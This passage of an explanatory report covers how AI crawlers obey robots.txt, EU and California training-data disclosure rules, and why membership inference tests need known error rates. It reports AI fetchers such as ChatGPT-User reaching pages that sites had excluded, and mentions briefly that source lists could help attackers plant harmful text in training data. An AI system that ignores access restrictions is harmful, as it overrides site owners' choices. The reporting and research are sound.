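| Intelligence gatherers | 81% | 37% | 9% |
| Headless browsers, which software controls | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Other | 49% | 12% | 2% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as the rules become stricter. The average compliance score fell from 62% for the delay to 31% for the single folder and 26% for the closed site. But many bots already left 30 seconds between requests before they were asked to, so a high score for the delay is weak evidence of obedience. The pattern also doesn't hold for the AI data scrapers, which complied most when the whole site was closed.

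Compliance varied widely between companies, which the averages don't show. Anthropic's training crawler, ClaudeBot, scored 100% on both access rules. OpenAI's GPTBot scored 31% when it was allowed to use one folder and 100% when the whole site was closed. ByteDance's Bytespider scored 0% and 3% under the same two rules. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to follow robots.txt, but ByteDance had not. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier, smaller study with a similar result. Six of the seven AI bots that visited its sites had promised to respect robots.txt and did so, while the seventh, Bytespider, did neither.

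Applebot scored only 4% when the site was closed, but it's hard to say whether that counts as disobedience. Apple says that Applebot respects robots.txt, but also that it follows Googlebot's rules if a file has rules for Googlebot and none for Applebot. The university's file gave Googlebot access and didn't name Applebot. Applebot may therefore have been following Apple's published policy, even though the general ban applied to it under RFC 9309. Applebot was also by far the busiest AI search crawler in the logs, so it probably explains much of that group's low score.

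Google's crawlers conventionally fetch robots.txt every 24 hours, and other operators often do the same. A crawler that takes a page an hour after the editors close the site may therefore be relying on a copy fetched before the change. But fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers fetched the file at least once in every week-long window, and 15 of 47 bots never fetched it while the site was closed.

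The experiment used one site and ran the versions one after another, so a change in a crawler's schedule could look like a response to the rules. But a second team got a similar result for ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question. ChatGPT-User was the main AI assistant in the Duke data, where it scored 13% when one folder was open and 100% when the site was closed.

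In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (2025), Cui, Zha and colleagues at Illinois, Indiana and Nanyang Technological University set up a server and used robots.txt to bar ChatGPT-User from one folder. They then asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in that folder. Their log for 28 March 2025 shows that the bot fetched robots.txt and, within the same second, the forbidden page. In both studies, ChatGPT-User ignored a restriction on part of a site, although OpenAI stated in its documentation at the time that the bot honoured robots.txt.

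Cui and colleagues also asked ChatGPT for current prices and rankings from five sites that excluded ChatGPT-User. On average, 36% to 60% of the answers were correct, depending on the site. This is weaker evidence than the log, because ChatGPT could have found a film's ranking or a camera's price in a search engine's copy or on another site.

### How many sites exclude AI crawlers

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the best-known early audit, Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined 14,000 web domains used in AI training datasets. They found that within a year, robots.txt had come to restrict about 5% of all tokens in C4, a widely used dataset derived from Common Crawl, and over 28% of those from its most actively maintained sources.

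Later counts vary with the kind of site. Cui and colleagues collected 582,281 robots.txt files in April 2024 and found that about 7% named at least one of 18 bots linked to language models. Popular sites name such bots more often. In *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, Calvano (2025) found rules for GPTBot on almost 21% of the top 1,000 sites in July 2025. Zyte, a company that sells scraping tools, reported in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* (September 2026) that nearly 40% of top sites were closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt.

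Publishers are stricter still. In June 2025, 73% of a group of TollBit's partner sites excluded GPTBot and 81% excluded CCBot. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) found that the files of only 18 of 569 startup websites, or 3.2%, excluded a training crawler in October 2026. Startups generally want people to find their sites, and most of their pages are marketing and documentation.

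Many robots.txt files don't do what their owners presumably intended. Cui and colleagues found 74 that tried to exclude an AI bot with "Disallow: *" instead of "Disallow: /", including the one at weather.com. A common program for reading these files treats the mistaken version as permission to fetch everything. Another 1,583 domains, including that of the academic publisher Elsevier, excluded GPTBot completely but gave CCBot full access, so their pages could still reach OpenAI through Common Crawl.

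The researchers also found 98 sites whose terms prohibited AI training. Only 43 of them fully excluded GPTBot in robots.txt, and 18 gave all the training bots in the comparison full access. Logs from those 18 sites would show crawlers obeying robots.txt even if the publishers considered every visit a breach of their terms.

### Why reports give 13%, 15% and 30%

TollBit's figures, which come from websites that use its services, are probably the most widely quoted measure of how often crawlers ignore robots.txt. TollBit counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whether or not the bot's operator has promised to comply. It also has a commercial interest in the result, since publishers that no longer trust robots.txt are likely customers for its paywall.

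According to TollBit's 2025 report, AI bots bypassed robots.txt in 3.3% of requests in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports that TollBit's figure for the last quarter of 2025 was 30%. Press accounts that give 13% or 30% are citing TollBit's figures for different quarters.

This increase could have happened without any change in the bots' behaviour. Suppose a bot never reads robots.txt and requests one page from each of ten sites. If one site excludes it, its bypass rate is 10%. If two more sites add the same rule, the rate rises to 30%. TollBit's data shows that publishers were still adding exclusions in 2025, mostly for newer bots. To separate the effect of new exclusions from that of changed behaviour, TollBit would have to report the rate for a fixed group of sites whose rules stayed the same.

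Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, training crawls fell by about 15%, while fetches in response to users' questions rose by about 33%. ChatGPT-User had the highest bypass rate in the fourth quarter, with 42% of its requests going to sites that had excluded it. A publisher therefore can't rely on robots.txt to keep its articles out of ChatGPT's live answers. OpenAI uses a different bot, GPTBot, to crawl for training, so the 42% rate is little evidence of how it treats training opt-outs.

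The companies disagree about whether a fetch for a user should follow robots.txt. OpenAI removed its commitment that ChatGPT-User would follow the file on 9 December 2025. It now says the file may not apply because a person has asked for the page (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*). Perplexity takes the same position, while Anthropic says all three of its bots respect the file, including the one that fetches pages for users.

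TollBit's next report, *State of the Bots* (2026), covers the first half of 2026. Its main European result, according to PPC Land, is that about 15% of identified page fetchers reached disallowed addresses. This figure covers only European sites and leaves out training crawlers, so it doesn't show a fall from 30%. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and YouBot (from the search company You.com) each reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had excluded them.

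A low count of bypasses by another fetcher may only mean that few sites disallow it. For example, 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, Anthropic's fetcher, compared with 26% in North America.

### What a log can prove

A log is best at proving the first of the four facts a rights holder has to establish, which is that somebody copied the work. If the address in our newspaper's log is on OpenAI's list, the second line is strong evidence that OpenAI's crawler received the article on 9 March 2026. The publisher can use this evidence only if it kept the log. The Engelberg Center, a research centre at New York University, surveyed organisations that run online collections and found that few had been tracking bots before the traffic caused a crisis.

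The log also helps establish the second fact, whether a restriction applied. The first line shows that the crawler fetched robots.txt just before it took the article. With a dated copy of the file, this would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that it hadn't seen the rule. The log can't establish whether the rule was legally valid.

A log offers only indirect evidence of the third fact, use in training. OpenAI says that GPTBot gathers training data, so a visit from it suggests that OpenAI collected the article for training but doesn't show that OpenAI used it. Logs offer even less evidence about Google. A publisher can refuse the use of its content in some of Google's generative models by disallowing Google-Extended, but Mehri and colleagues explain that this is only a control setting and doesn't change what Googlebot crawls. The log would show Googlebot fetching the article for search whether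 or not Google honoured the refusal.

The log doesn't show whether the visitor had a licence. Frequent visits may be a sign that it did. TollBit found that in the second quarter of 2025, ChatGPT-User made 88% more requests per page to publishers that had deals with OpenAI than to other publishers.

A lack of suspicious visits in a site's logs is weak evidence that a developer doesn't have its articles, because the developer can get them from Common Crawl or from companies that crawl sites and resell what they collect. Reddit has sued SerpApi, which, according to TollBit, takes Reddit content from Google's search results without ever accessing Reddit's servers.

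Cui and colleagues tried to get past this limit by testing the models themselves. They took sentences from sites that excluded AI bots and asked models to supply the next sentence. GPT-4o mini produced a close match for 65 of 1,796 sentences, but its prompts included words from the correct answer, which makes a match less surprising. The researchers also acknowledge that the text could have come from a reseller or a licensing deal. Nor can the matches prove that GPTBot ignored an opt-out. All 1,796 sentences date from before 10 May 2023, and OpenAI didn't announce GPTBot until that August, so no publisher could have excluded it by name when the sentences appeared.

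## What developers disclose about their training data

A server log can't show what a developer trained on, but the developer has that information. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers to publish a summary of their training data, and a similar California law took effect in January 2026. The leading AI companies now publish EU summaries for many of their models. These summaries typically name a crawler or a public dataset but not the websites the company crawled, so a site's owner usually can't find out whether a model was trained on it.

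### What Article 53(1)(d) requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of all general-purpose models on the EU market, including open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content on a form the Commission supplies. The law's preamble sets two aims that are hard to reconcile. The summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, but it should also respect trade secrets and be "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed.

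The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warns that a provider could gain extra time by presenting its next model as an update of an old one. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office began sending providers formal questions on 24 August 2026.

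The form and its instructions are in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The provider first identifies itself and the model, then gives the date of its newest data, the main languages and the approximate amount of text, images, audio and video. The form has only three size bands for text, and the top one starts at 10 trillion tokens. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that a small open model from Hugging Face falls into the same band as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

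The main part of the form deals with sources, and the required detail varies widely:

| Source of the data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Content licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which media |
| Other private datasets | Names if already public, otherwise a general description |
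| Its own crawling | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour, the collection period, the kinds of site, and the domains that supplied the most content |
| Users | Whether it trained on their prompts or on data from its other services, and which services |
| Other AI models | Which models produced synthetic training data |
| Anything else, such as books it scanned | A description in words |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. A provider with 10 trillion tokens of public text could therefore leave a 300-billion-token dataset unnamed, even though that is enough text to train a small language model.

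In the last part of the form, the provider describes how it respected opt-outs under the Copyright Directive and how it removed illegal content.

### The list of domains

The most useful field for a website owner is the list of domains. A provider that ran its own crawler must list the top 10% of the domains it used, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms list 5% of their domains or 1,000, whichever is lower. If each used two million domains, a large provider would list 200,000 and a start-up 1,000.

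If a provider listed a newspaper's domain, it would be admitting that it trained on something from that site, but not on any particular article. Absence from the list would not show that a site went unused, since a local paper with a few thousand articles could easily fall below the cut-off. A blogger on a larger platform would learn little either way, because the provider has to list only the platform's domain.

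Even a complete domain list could leave out the source of our March 2022 newspaper article. The list covers only what the developer crawled itself or had others crawl on its behalf. The article reached the developer through Common Crawl, which counts as a public dataset on this form, so the developer could write "Common Crawl" without listing the newspaper's domain.

The Commission chose not to require a list of works, reasoning that the Act calls only for a summary. Providers may still add individual works and page addresses. They don't have to name the publishers that licensed content to them or give the proportions in which they mixed their sources. They also don't have to report pages that a chatbot looks up to answer a question, unless the model is trained on them.

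For domains that aren't on the list, the European Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped protected content from a given domain and used it for training. Answering is voluntary, and the Commission set no deadline for it. A provider could also read the recommendation as covering only its own scraping, which would again leave out Common Crawl.

Authors' groups had repeatedly called for more detailed disclosure, and the European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) criticises the final template.

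### How researchers find and grade the summaries

There is no central register of summaries, so Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for them with search engines and AI search tools, and by hand through model pages, legal pages and technical reports. In January 2026, more than five months after the duty began, they found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The four they found came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-model company Bria AI. They also assessed a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but didn't carry its title.

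The researchers scored each document on up to 242 items. One evaluator gave each item 1, 0.5 or 0, with more weight for important information, and a second checked the scores. The scores produce two grades, each from A+ to F. The transparency grade measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade measures whether people can find the summary and understand it well enough to act on it.

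The Swiss summary for Apertus, a family of open models, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 document scored 33% and 25%. Asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

Many more summaries appeared around 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty. As of 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted 39 summaries and 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It had graded 38 of the 39, mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. It found no provider that named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers said they used Common Crawl but didn't specify which of its dated releases,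 so nobody could check which pages those releases contained.

By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. It also listed 46 models for which the lab had found no summary but which seemed to need one, including 14 from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. The lab calls that list preliminary. One summary can legally cover several models, so some of the 46 may not need their own.

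| Developer | Graded summaries | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | B+ to A+ |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |

The small open developers at the top have an easier template to fill in. They train mostly on public datasets that they can name without revealing anything confidential, and the graders skip questions that don't apply. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. These differences don't explain why larger companies leave out details that do apply to them.

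The grades are a rough guide to what a website owner can learn. Each grade averages the parts of the form, so good answers elsewhere can make up for a missing domain list. The graders also treat optional fields as mandatory, so a low grade doesn't necessarily mean that a provider broke the law. They can't compare a closed model's summary with its training data. Maynard notes that nobody audits the answers, so a clear and complete summary could get a good grade even if parts of it were false.

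### Looking up one website

Suppose our newspaper wants to know whether Apertus 1.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was trained on its site. The Apertus summary received grades of B+ and A+, and the Astra summary received C+ and D+.

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names the large datasets used to train Apertus 1.5 and links to them and to a full list of the pre-training datasets. One of these datasets is FineWeb-2, a collection of web text from Common Crawl. Such datasets usually keep each page's address, so the newspaper can search for its own domain. It can also search for sentences from its articles to find syndicated copies on other sites.

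If the article from March 2022 is there, the newspaper has to find out whether the institute removed it before training. The institute says it removed all pages from websites that blocked at least one common AI crawler as of January 2025, including pages from crawls as far back as 2013. The newspaper added its block in August 2023, so its own copy of the article should be gone. If the editors had waited until March 2025 to add the block, the article might have stayed in. The institute has published the code it used to prepare text for the first version of Apertus, and it promises to publish the code for version 1.5 along with the datasets it republishes. The newspaper could use these to check the filtering.

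The Swiss summary also lacks details about crawled data. The institute ticked "yes" to using crawlers but gave no crawler name, collection period or domains, as the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* notes. The newspaper therefore can't search the data those crawlers collected. For two image datasets, the institute applied opt-outs only to websites on its existing list, so it may have missed an opt-out on a photographer's small site.

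OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the newspaper much less to search. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, with no release date. It names GPTBot as the crawler and gives a collection period of about March 2013 to May 2026, which begins before OpenAI existed. In the field for domain names, OpenAI listed kinds of site instead:

- collections of technical material, such as research papers and patents
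- official and legal sources
- services where people store and share documents
- sites for communities or a general audience
- portals for particular regions

News sites aren't in this list, but OpenAI introduced it with the word "include", so the newspaper can't conclude that OpenAI left news out.

The template's licensing field offers "yes" and "no", but OpenAI added a third box, "Other". It explained that its partnerships may include rights to display content or access to archives, and that it doesn't pursue them solely to get publicly available data. A reader can't tell from this whether any publisher has licensed its articles for training this model.

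The opt-out answers are more informative. OpenAI says that GPTBot is designed to respect robots.txt, and that the company also takes steps to apply opt-outs, including rules for GPTBot, to public web datasets where the signals are available. This could help sites that block GPTBot but allow Common Crawl's crawler, but OpenAI doesn't say what date the robots.txt files it used were from. If it used a recent file, it should have removed our newspaper's article, but if it used the one from March 2022, when the site allowed every crawler, the article could have stayed.

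The newspaper can therefore check Apertus's named datasets for its articles, but it can't do the same for Astra. For Astra, the paper could look for GPTBot in its own server logs or write to OpenAI about its domain. The Astra summary gives a postal address in Dublin but no procedure for such requests.

### California's AB 2013

California's own disclosure law, AB 2013, was passed in September 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), developers must publish a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites before offering Californians a generative AI system or a substantial update to one. The law covers systems released since 1 January 2022, including some older models whose providers have until August 2027 to publish a summary in the EU.

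The summary must cover 12 topics. They include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the types and number of data points, as a range if necessary
- whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- when the developer collected it
- whether the developer cleaned the data or used synthetic data

None of the topics requires developers to list domains, name crawlers or explain how they handled opt-outs. The law sets no penalties of its own, but the state could probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

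OpenAI published a single disclosure for all its systems, which groups the data into broad categories such as public material, data from partners, contributions from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says there that it began collecting data around 2018, about five years after the start date in its Astra summary. The earlier date may refer to the age of archived pages, but OpenAI doesn't explain it in the EU document. xAI, the developer of Grok, also named only broad groups of sources. An illustrator could use such a disclosure to identify a possible source or period, but not to look up a particular drawing.

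### Why developers disclose so little

xAI has made the most detailed case for secrecy, in a lawsuit against California over AB 2013. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Developers spend heavily on finding good data, and xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. If the state forces it to give up trade secrets, xAI says, it is taking the company's property without compensation.

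In March 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-data law while xAI's case against it continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge found xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry insufficient. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the property claim was too abstract because xAI first had to show that the information it would have to publish was a trade secret.

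Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argues that the training-data summaries the EU requires would reveal no real secrets, because all the large developers train on roughly the same public web and their lists of top domains would look nearly identical. Nobody can confirm this without those lists, but it is plausible for ordinary websites. The EU's template for the summaries already protects much of what is likely to differ, such as the data mix and the names of private datasets that aren't publicly known.

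Publishing a list of sources could also create a security risk, because someone who wanted to plant harmful text in a model's training data would know which sites to target. This is a reasonable argument against publishing every page address, but a weaker one against listing the largest domains. An attacker can already guess many of those, and Common Crawl's use in training is public knowledge.

Training datasets are so large that developers have a good reason not to list every work. GPT-6 Astra trained on more than 10 trillion tokens and over a billion images, and many web pages don't identify the owner of everything on them. Listing domains is much easier, since software can count how much text came from each. OpenAI says it removed sites known for persistent copyright infringement, so it already filters by domain. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*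 (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that well-funded companies should be able to complete the template if small developers can.

Developers may also have been waiting to see what the AI Office would accept. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January 2026 that they were still working out what the law required. A month earlier, Open Future had suggested that providers were delaying until enforcement began. OpenAI's timing fits that explanation. Version 1 of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office could act and months after the model's release.

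Besides its trade-secret claim, xAI argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and wants the courts to apply their strictest test. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, so a lighter test applies. Bernal considered them probably commercial speech and applied an intermediate test. The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. As of 28 November, the court had not ruled and AB 2013 remained in force.

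The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page about its brief in the case, argues that the public needs to know more about how companies build AI systems. The legal think tank LawAI warns that xAI's reasoning, if broadly accepted, would also call into question California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

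## Why a detection score needs a known error rate

A publisher that can't find its articles in a developer's disclosures can test the model instead. Many tests measure how well the model predicts an article's wording, because training on a text usually makes a model better at predicting it. But a model may predict an article well because the article is full of stock phrases, or because another site's version was in the training data. A high score is evidence of use only if the tester knows how often a model that had never trained on the article would score as high. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can measure that rate.

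### Thirty flags in a thousand articles

Suppose our newspaper tests 1,000 articles and the test flags 30. If the test wrongly flags one unused article in 1,000, the newspaper should expect about one false flag, so 30 flags are strong evidence that the developer used some of the articles. If the test wrongly flags 3% of unused articles, the newspaper should expect about 30 flags even if the developer used none.

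Even at the lower rate of one in a thousand, a single flag would mean little. If errors on different articles are independent, the chance of at least one false flag among 1,000 unused articles is 63%. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on privacy tests that uses the same example rate, warns against trying several tests or thresholds and then choosing one, because this raises the real error rate above the stated one.

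The share of screened documents that the developer used also matters. Banaei and colleagues calculate that if the developer had used 0.2% of them, more than 99 of every 100 documents flagged by their test at a 1% false-positive rate would be false positives. If the developer had used half of them, 21 of every 100 flagged documents would be false positives.

### The comparison model nobody can train

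Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that outsiders can't establish the false-positive rate for a commercial model at all. Their argument has four steps:

1. To accuse a developer convincingly, a publisher must show that the test would rarely flag the article if the developer hadn't trained on it.
2. The chance of a false flag depends on how the developer's model would have behaved without that article.
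3. Outsiders can't train that model. They don't know the rest of the data or the exact method, and large models cost too much to retrain repeatedly.
4. None of the substitutes that researchers have proposed gives the same error rate.

To make the second step precise, they imagine a developer that has collected the article and then flips a coin. If the coin lands heads, the developer trains on everything, and if it lands tails, the developer removes the article before training. The false-positive rate is the chance that the test flags the article when it has been removed. Training involves random choices, so measuring this chance would take many training runs.

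The third step is strong for closed models such as GPT-6 Astra but weaker for open models with published data and training recipes. Banaei and colleagues obtained the missing comparison for one small open model by repeating its training and flipping coins to decide which documents to add. A court could in principle order a company to retrain its model, but a search of the training data would cost much less and answer the question directly. The fourth step is the most open to dispute, because it has to rule out every substitute.

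### Comparing old articles with new ones

The simplest substitute is to run the test on articles published after the developer finished collecting data. The model can't have trained on them, so every article the test flags is a false positive.

Zhang and colleagues object that this measures one model's errors on many other articles, while the accusation concerns one article. Suppose half of all training runs without our harbour-fire article would by chance produce a model that predicts it very well, and no run would do this for any newer article. A tester who checked only the newer articles would report no false positives, but the false positive rate for the harbour-fire article would be 50%. The example is artificial, but it shows that a low average error rate doesn't guarantee a low rate for an article the publisher has singled out.

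Old and new articles also differ in ways that have nothing to do with training. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that such differences had badly affected published research. On all eight membership inference benchmarks it examined, simple classifiers that used only the texts beat the best published result from a test that used a model.

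In WikiMIA, one of these benchmarks, the used texts come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the unused texts from pages about events after the start of 2023. Das and colleagues first tried a rule that labeled a text "used" if the latest date in it fell before 2023. At a 5% false-positive rate, this rule detected 52.3% of the used texts, compared with 43.2% for the best published test. A classifier based on which words appeared in the text detected 94.7%.

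| Benchmark | Clue in the texts | Best test that consulted the model | Classifier that didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia) | Dates and vocabulary | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier ones against one later month | Years of the works cited | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Formatting of the preface | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Characters that a translation program rarely produces | 2.5% | 8.9% |

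*Share of used items detected, at a false-positive rate of 5% for WikiMIA and 1% for the others.*

Researchers had tried to avoid the problem in some of these benchmarks. The Gutenberg benchmark included only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg had added the books not used for training to its site later, after changing the web links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html". Another benchmark compared arXiv papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a term from a conference's submission template.

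The tests may still have detected some training, but the benchmarks can't show that they did. Our newspaper would have the same problem if it compared its articles from 2022 with those from 2026. The model might predict the newer articles less well only because they mention people and events that weren't in its training data.

Das and colleagues recommend evaluating tests on models whose developers randomly split one pool of documents into a part used for training and a part left out. This removes the difference in dates between the two parts, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the resulting error rate applies only to that model and data, and a commercial model may behave differently.

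Later work has found similar problems in other kinds of test. *Leak It* (2026) examined tests that only sample a model's output. Adding the best set of sampling scores to a classifier that used only the texts raised its AUC by 0.016, which could easily be due to chance. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) used a public index to count exactly how often sentences appeared in the training data of two open model families. At ordinary levels of duplication, the models showed at most a faint trace of training on a sentence, and the choice of comparison sentences could create an apparent signal.

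### Closer matches, drafts and synthetic text

A tester can narrow the gap in dates by comparing articles from just before and just after the model's cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Zhang and colleagues accept that this helps, but it covers only a few weeks of articles. The stated cutoff may also be wrong, and the developer may have crawled the newspaper's site long before that date. If so, the test would look for articles the developer never had and miss the older ones it used.

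Cooper and colleagues later proposed a way to get a guaranteed error rate from a single model. They compare the suspect text's score with the scores of many texts that the developer didn't use for training, selected in the same way as the suspect text. With 999 of these unused texts, a suspect text that the developer also didn't use has at most a 1% chance of scoring in the top ten of the 1,000. The guarantee is an average over texts drawn by the same rule, so it wouldn't hold for an article that a publisher picked because of its high score. It also requires the unused texts to be a good match for the suspect text. In their Wikipedia experiment, the used entries dated from 2021 to 2023 and the unused ones from 2024, so the difference in dates could have affected the scores.

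Another proposal is to compare a published article with its unpublished drafts. Final versions tend to be more polished, which may make them easier to predict. Publication also changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. If a developer later removed every excerpt of the books from its training data, the resulting model would still predict the Harry Potter version better than a Leo Osborne version, because the data would still contain reviews, Wikipedia pages and fan sites about Harry Potter. News articles that other sites quote or discuss have the same effect on a smaller scale.

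Collection-level tests pool weak evidence from many documents, but they need texts that were not used in training for comparison. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposed generating these texts. The method trains a text generator on part of the suspect collection, uses it to write new endings for other passages, then corrects for the remaining differences between real and generated endings.

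*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tried this method on small benchmark datasets. The method was right in only 12 of 32 cases and missed nearly all the data the models had trained on. A classifier could distinguish real endings from generated ones without using the suspect model. In a larger test on Common Crawl text, real and generated endings were almost indistinguishable, so the method may suit a publisher with a large archive better than one with a few hundred articles.

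### Evidence with a calculable error rate

A publisher can do without the missing comparison by making a random choice before publication. Suppose our newspaper chooses one of 1,000 code numbers at random and hides it in an article's web page. After the developer trains its model, the newspaper ranks all 1,000 numbers by how well the model predicts them. If the developer never used the page, the hidden number has a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten.

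In general, if the publisher draws from *N* equally likely candidates and counts a rank of *k* or better as a detection, the false-positive rate is at most *k*/*N*. This is because at most *k* candidates can rank in any model's top *k*, and if the model never trained on the chosen candidate, its ranking is independent of the draw. The model may happen to predict some number unusually well, but the newspaper is unlikely to have chosen that number.

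This reasoning fails if the random choice affects other training data, as Harry Potter's name did. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept random strings that crawlers collect but readers are unlikely to see, and watermarks, which are random patterns in word choice. Neither can help with our article from March 2022, because the newspaper published it without a mark.

Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction of a long, unpredictable passage as evidence that a model trained on it. Their rough limit on the false-positive rate is the number of prompts the tester could try divided by the number of plausible continuations. The prompt "1 2 3 4" has one obvious continuation, so the answer "5 6 7 8" is not evidence of what the model trained on. The opening of a news story could continue in countless ways, and a model that hadn't trained on the story is very unlikely to produce the next 50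 tokens exactly. The limit rests on an informal argument rather than a measurement, because nobody can count the plausible continuations and the formula wrongly assumes they are equally likely. For long passages, though, the margin is probably large enough to keep false positives rare.

### Four cases for a syndicated article

Even a perfect comparison model might not show which copy of an article a developer used. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests often flag unused items that closely resemble used ones. They describe how an accused party could discredit such evidence by demonstrating these errors to a judge or jury.

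Liu and colleagues stated the objection precisely in their study of near-duplicates. A developer may have trained on the newspaper's exact article, a near-duplicate from another site, both or neither. Researchers usually set a test's threshold by comparing models trained on the exact article with models trained on neither version. But the article also counts as unused if the developer trained only on the near-duplicate, and the threshold doesn't limit how often the test flags the article in that case.

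Their proposition gives the real false-positive rate as a weighted average:

FPR = (1 − π) × P<sub>neither</sub> + π × P<sub>duplicate only</sub>

Here π is the share of unused articles that have a near-duplicate in the training data, and each P is the share of articles the test flags, first among those without a near-duplicate and then among those with one. The result follows because every unused article belongs to one of these two groups, and the tester has controlled only the first P. If the test flags 1% of articles without a near-duplicate and 99.7% of those with one, and 30% of unused articles have a near-duplicate, then the test wrongly flags 30.6% of unused articles.

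The news experiment that gave the 99.7% figure used 200 passages with near-duplicates and 100 without. Each of 128 copies of a small open model was fine-tuned, or further trained, on a random selection of these passages. Half of the copies were also trained on the near-duplicates.

When the data contained no near-duplicates, a test calibrated to a 1% false-positive rate was about 62 times as likely to flag a used passage as an unused one. Near-duplicates made it flag nearly every passage, used or unused, so a flag no longer indicated whether that exact passage had been used.

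A simpler version of the test, with one threshold for all passages, shows what happens in each case:

| What the model trained on | Flagged at the usual threshold | Flagged at a threshold that allows for near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 5%, by design | 5% or less |
| Only a near-duplicate | 88% | 5% |
| Only the exact passage | 34% | 0% |
| Both | 99% | 17% |

At the usual threshold, the test flagged unused passages with a near-duplicate in the training data far more often than passages the model had trained on without a near-duplicate. Raising the threshold prevented most of these false flags, but the test then missed every trained-on passage that had no near-duplicate. For the 100 passages with no near-duplicates, the usual threshold gave only 1.2% false flags, so a badly set threshold doesn't explain the errors.

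Removing near-duplicates before training, as developers often do, didn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues removed the closest matches and retrained the models. At a 5% setting, the test still flagged 92% to 99% of unused passages whose remaining near-duplicates were less similar. The figure fell to 10% when they replaced the near-duplicates with paraphrases that shared almost no wording, so the test was mostly responding to shared wording.

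A tester could train the comparison models on near-duplicates of the passage, but would have to find enough of them. For passages with eight near-duplicates, the false-positive rate was 70% when one was included and 6% when four were.

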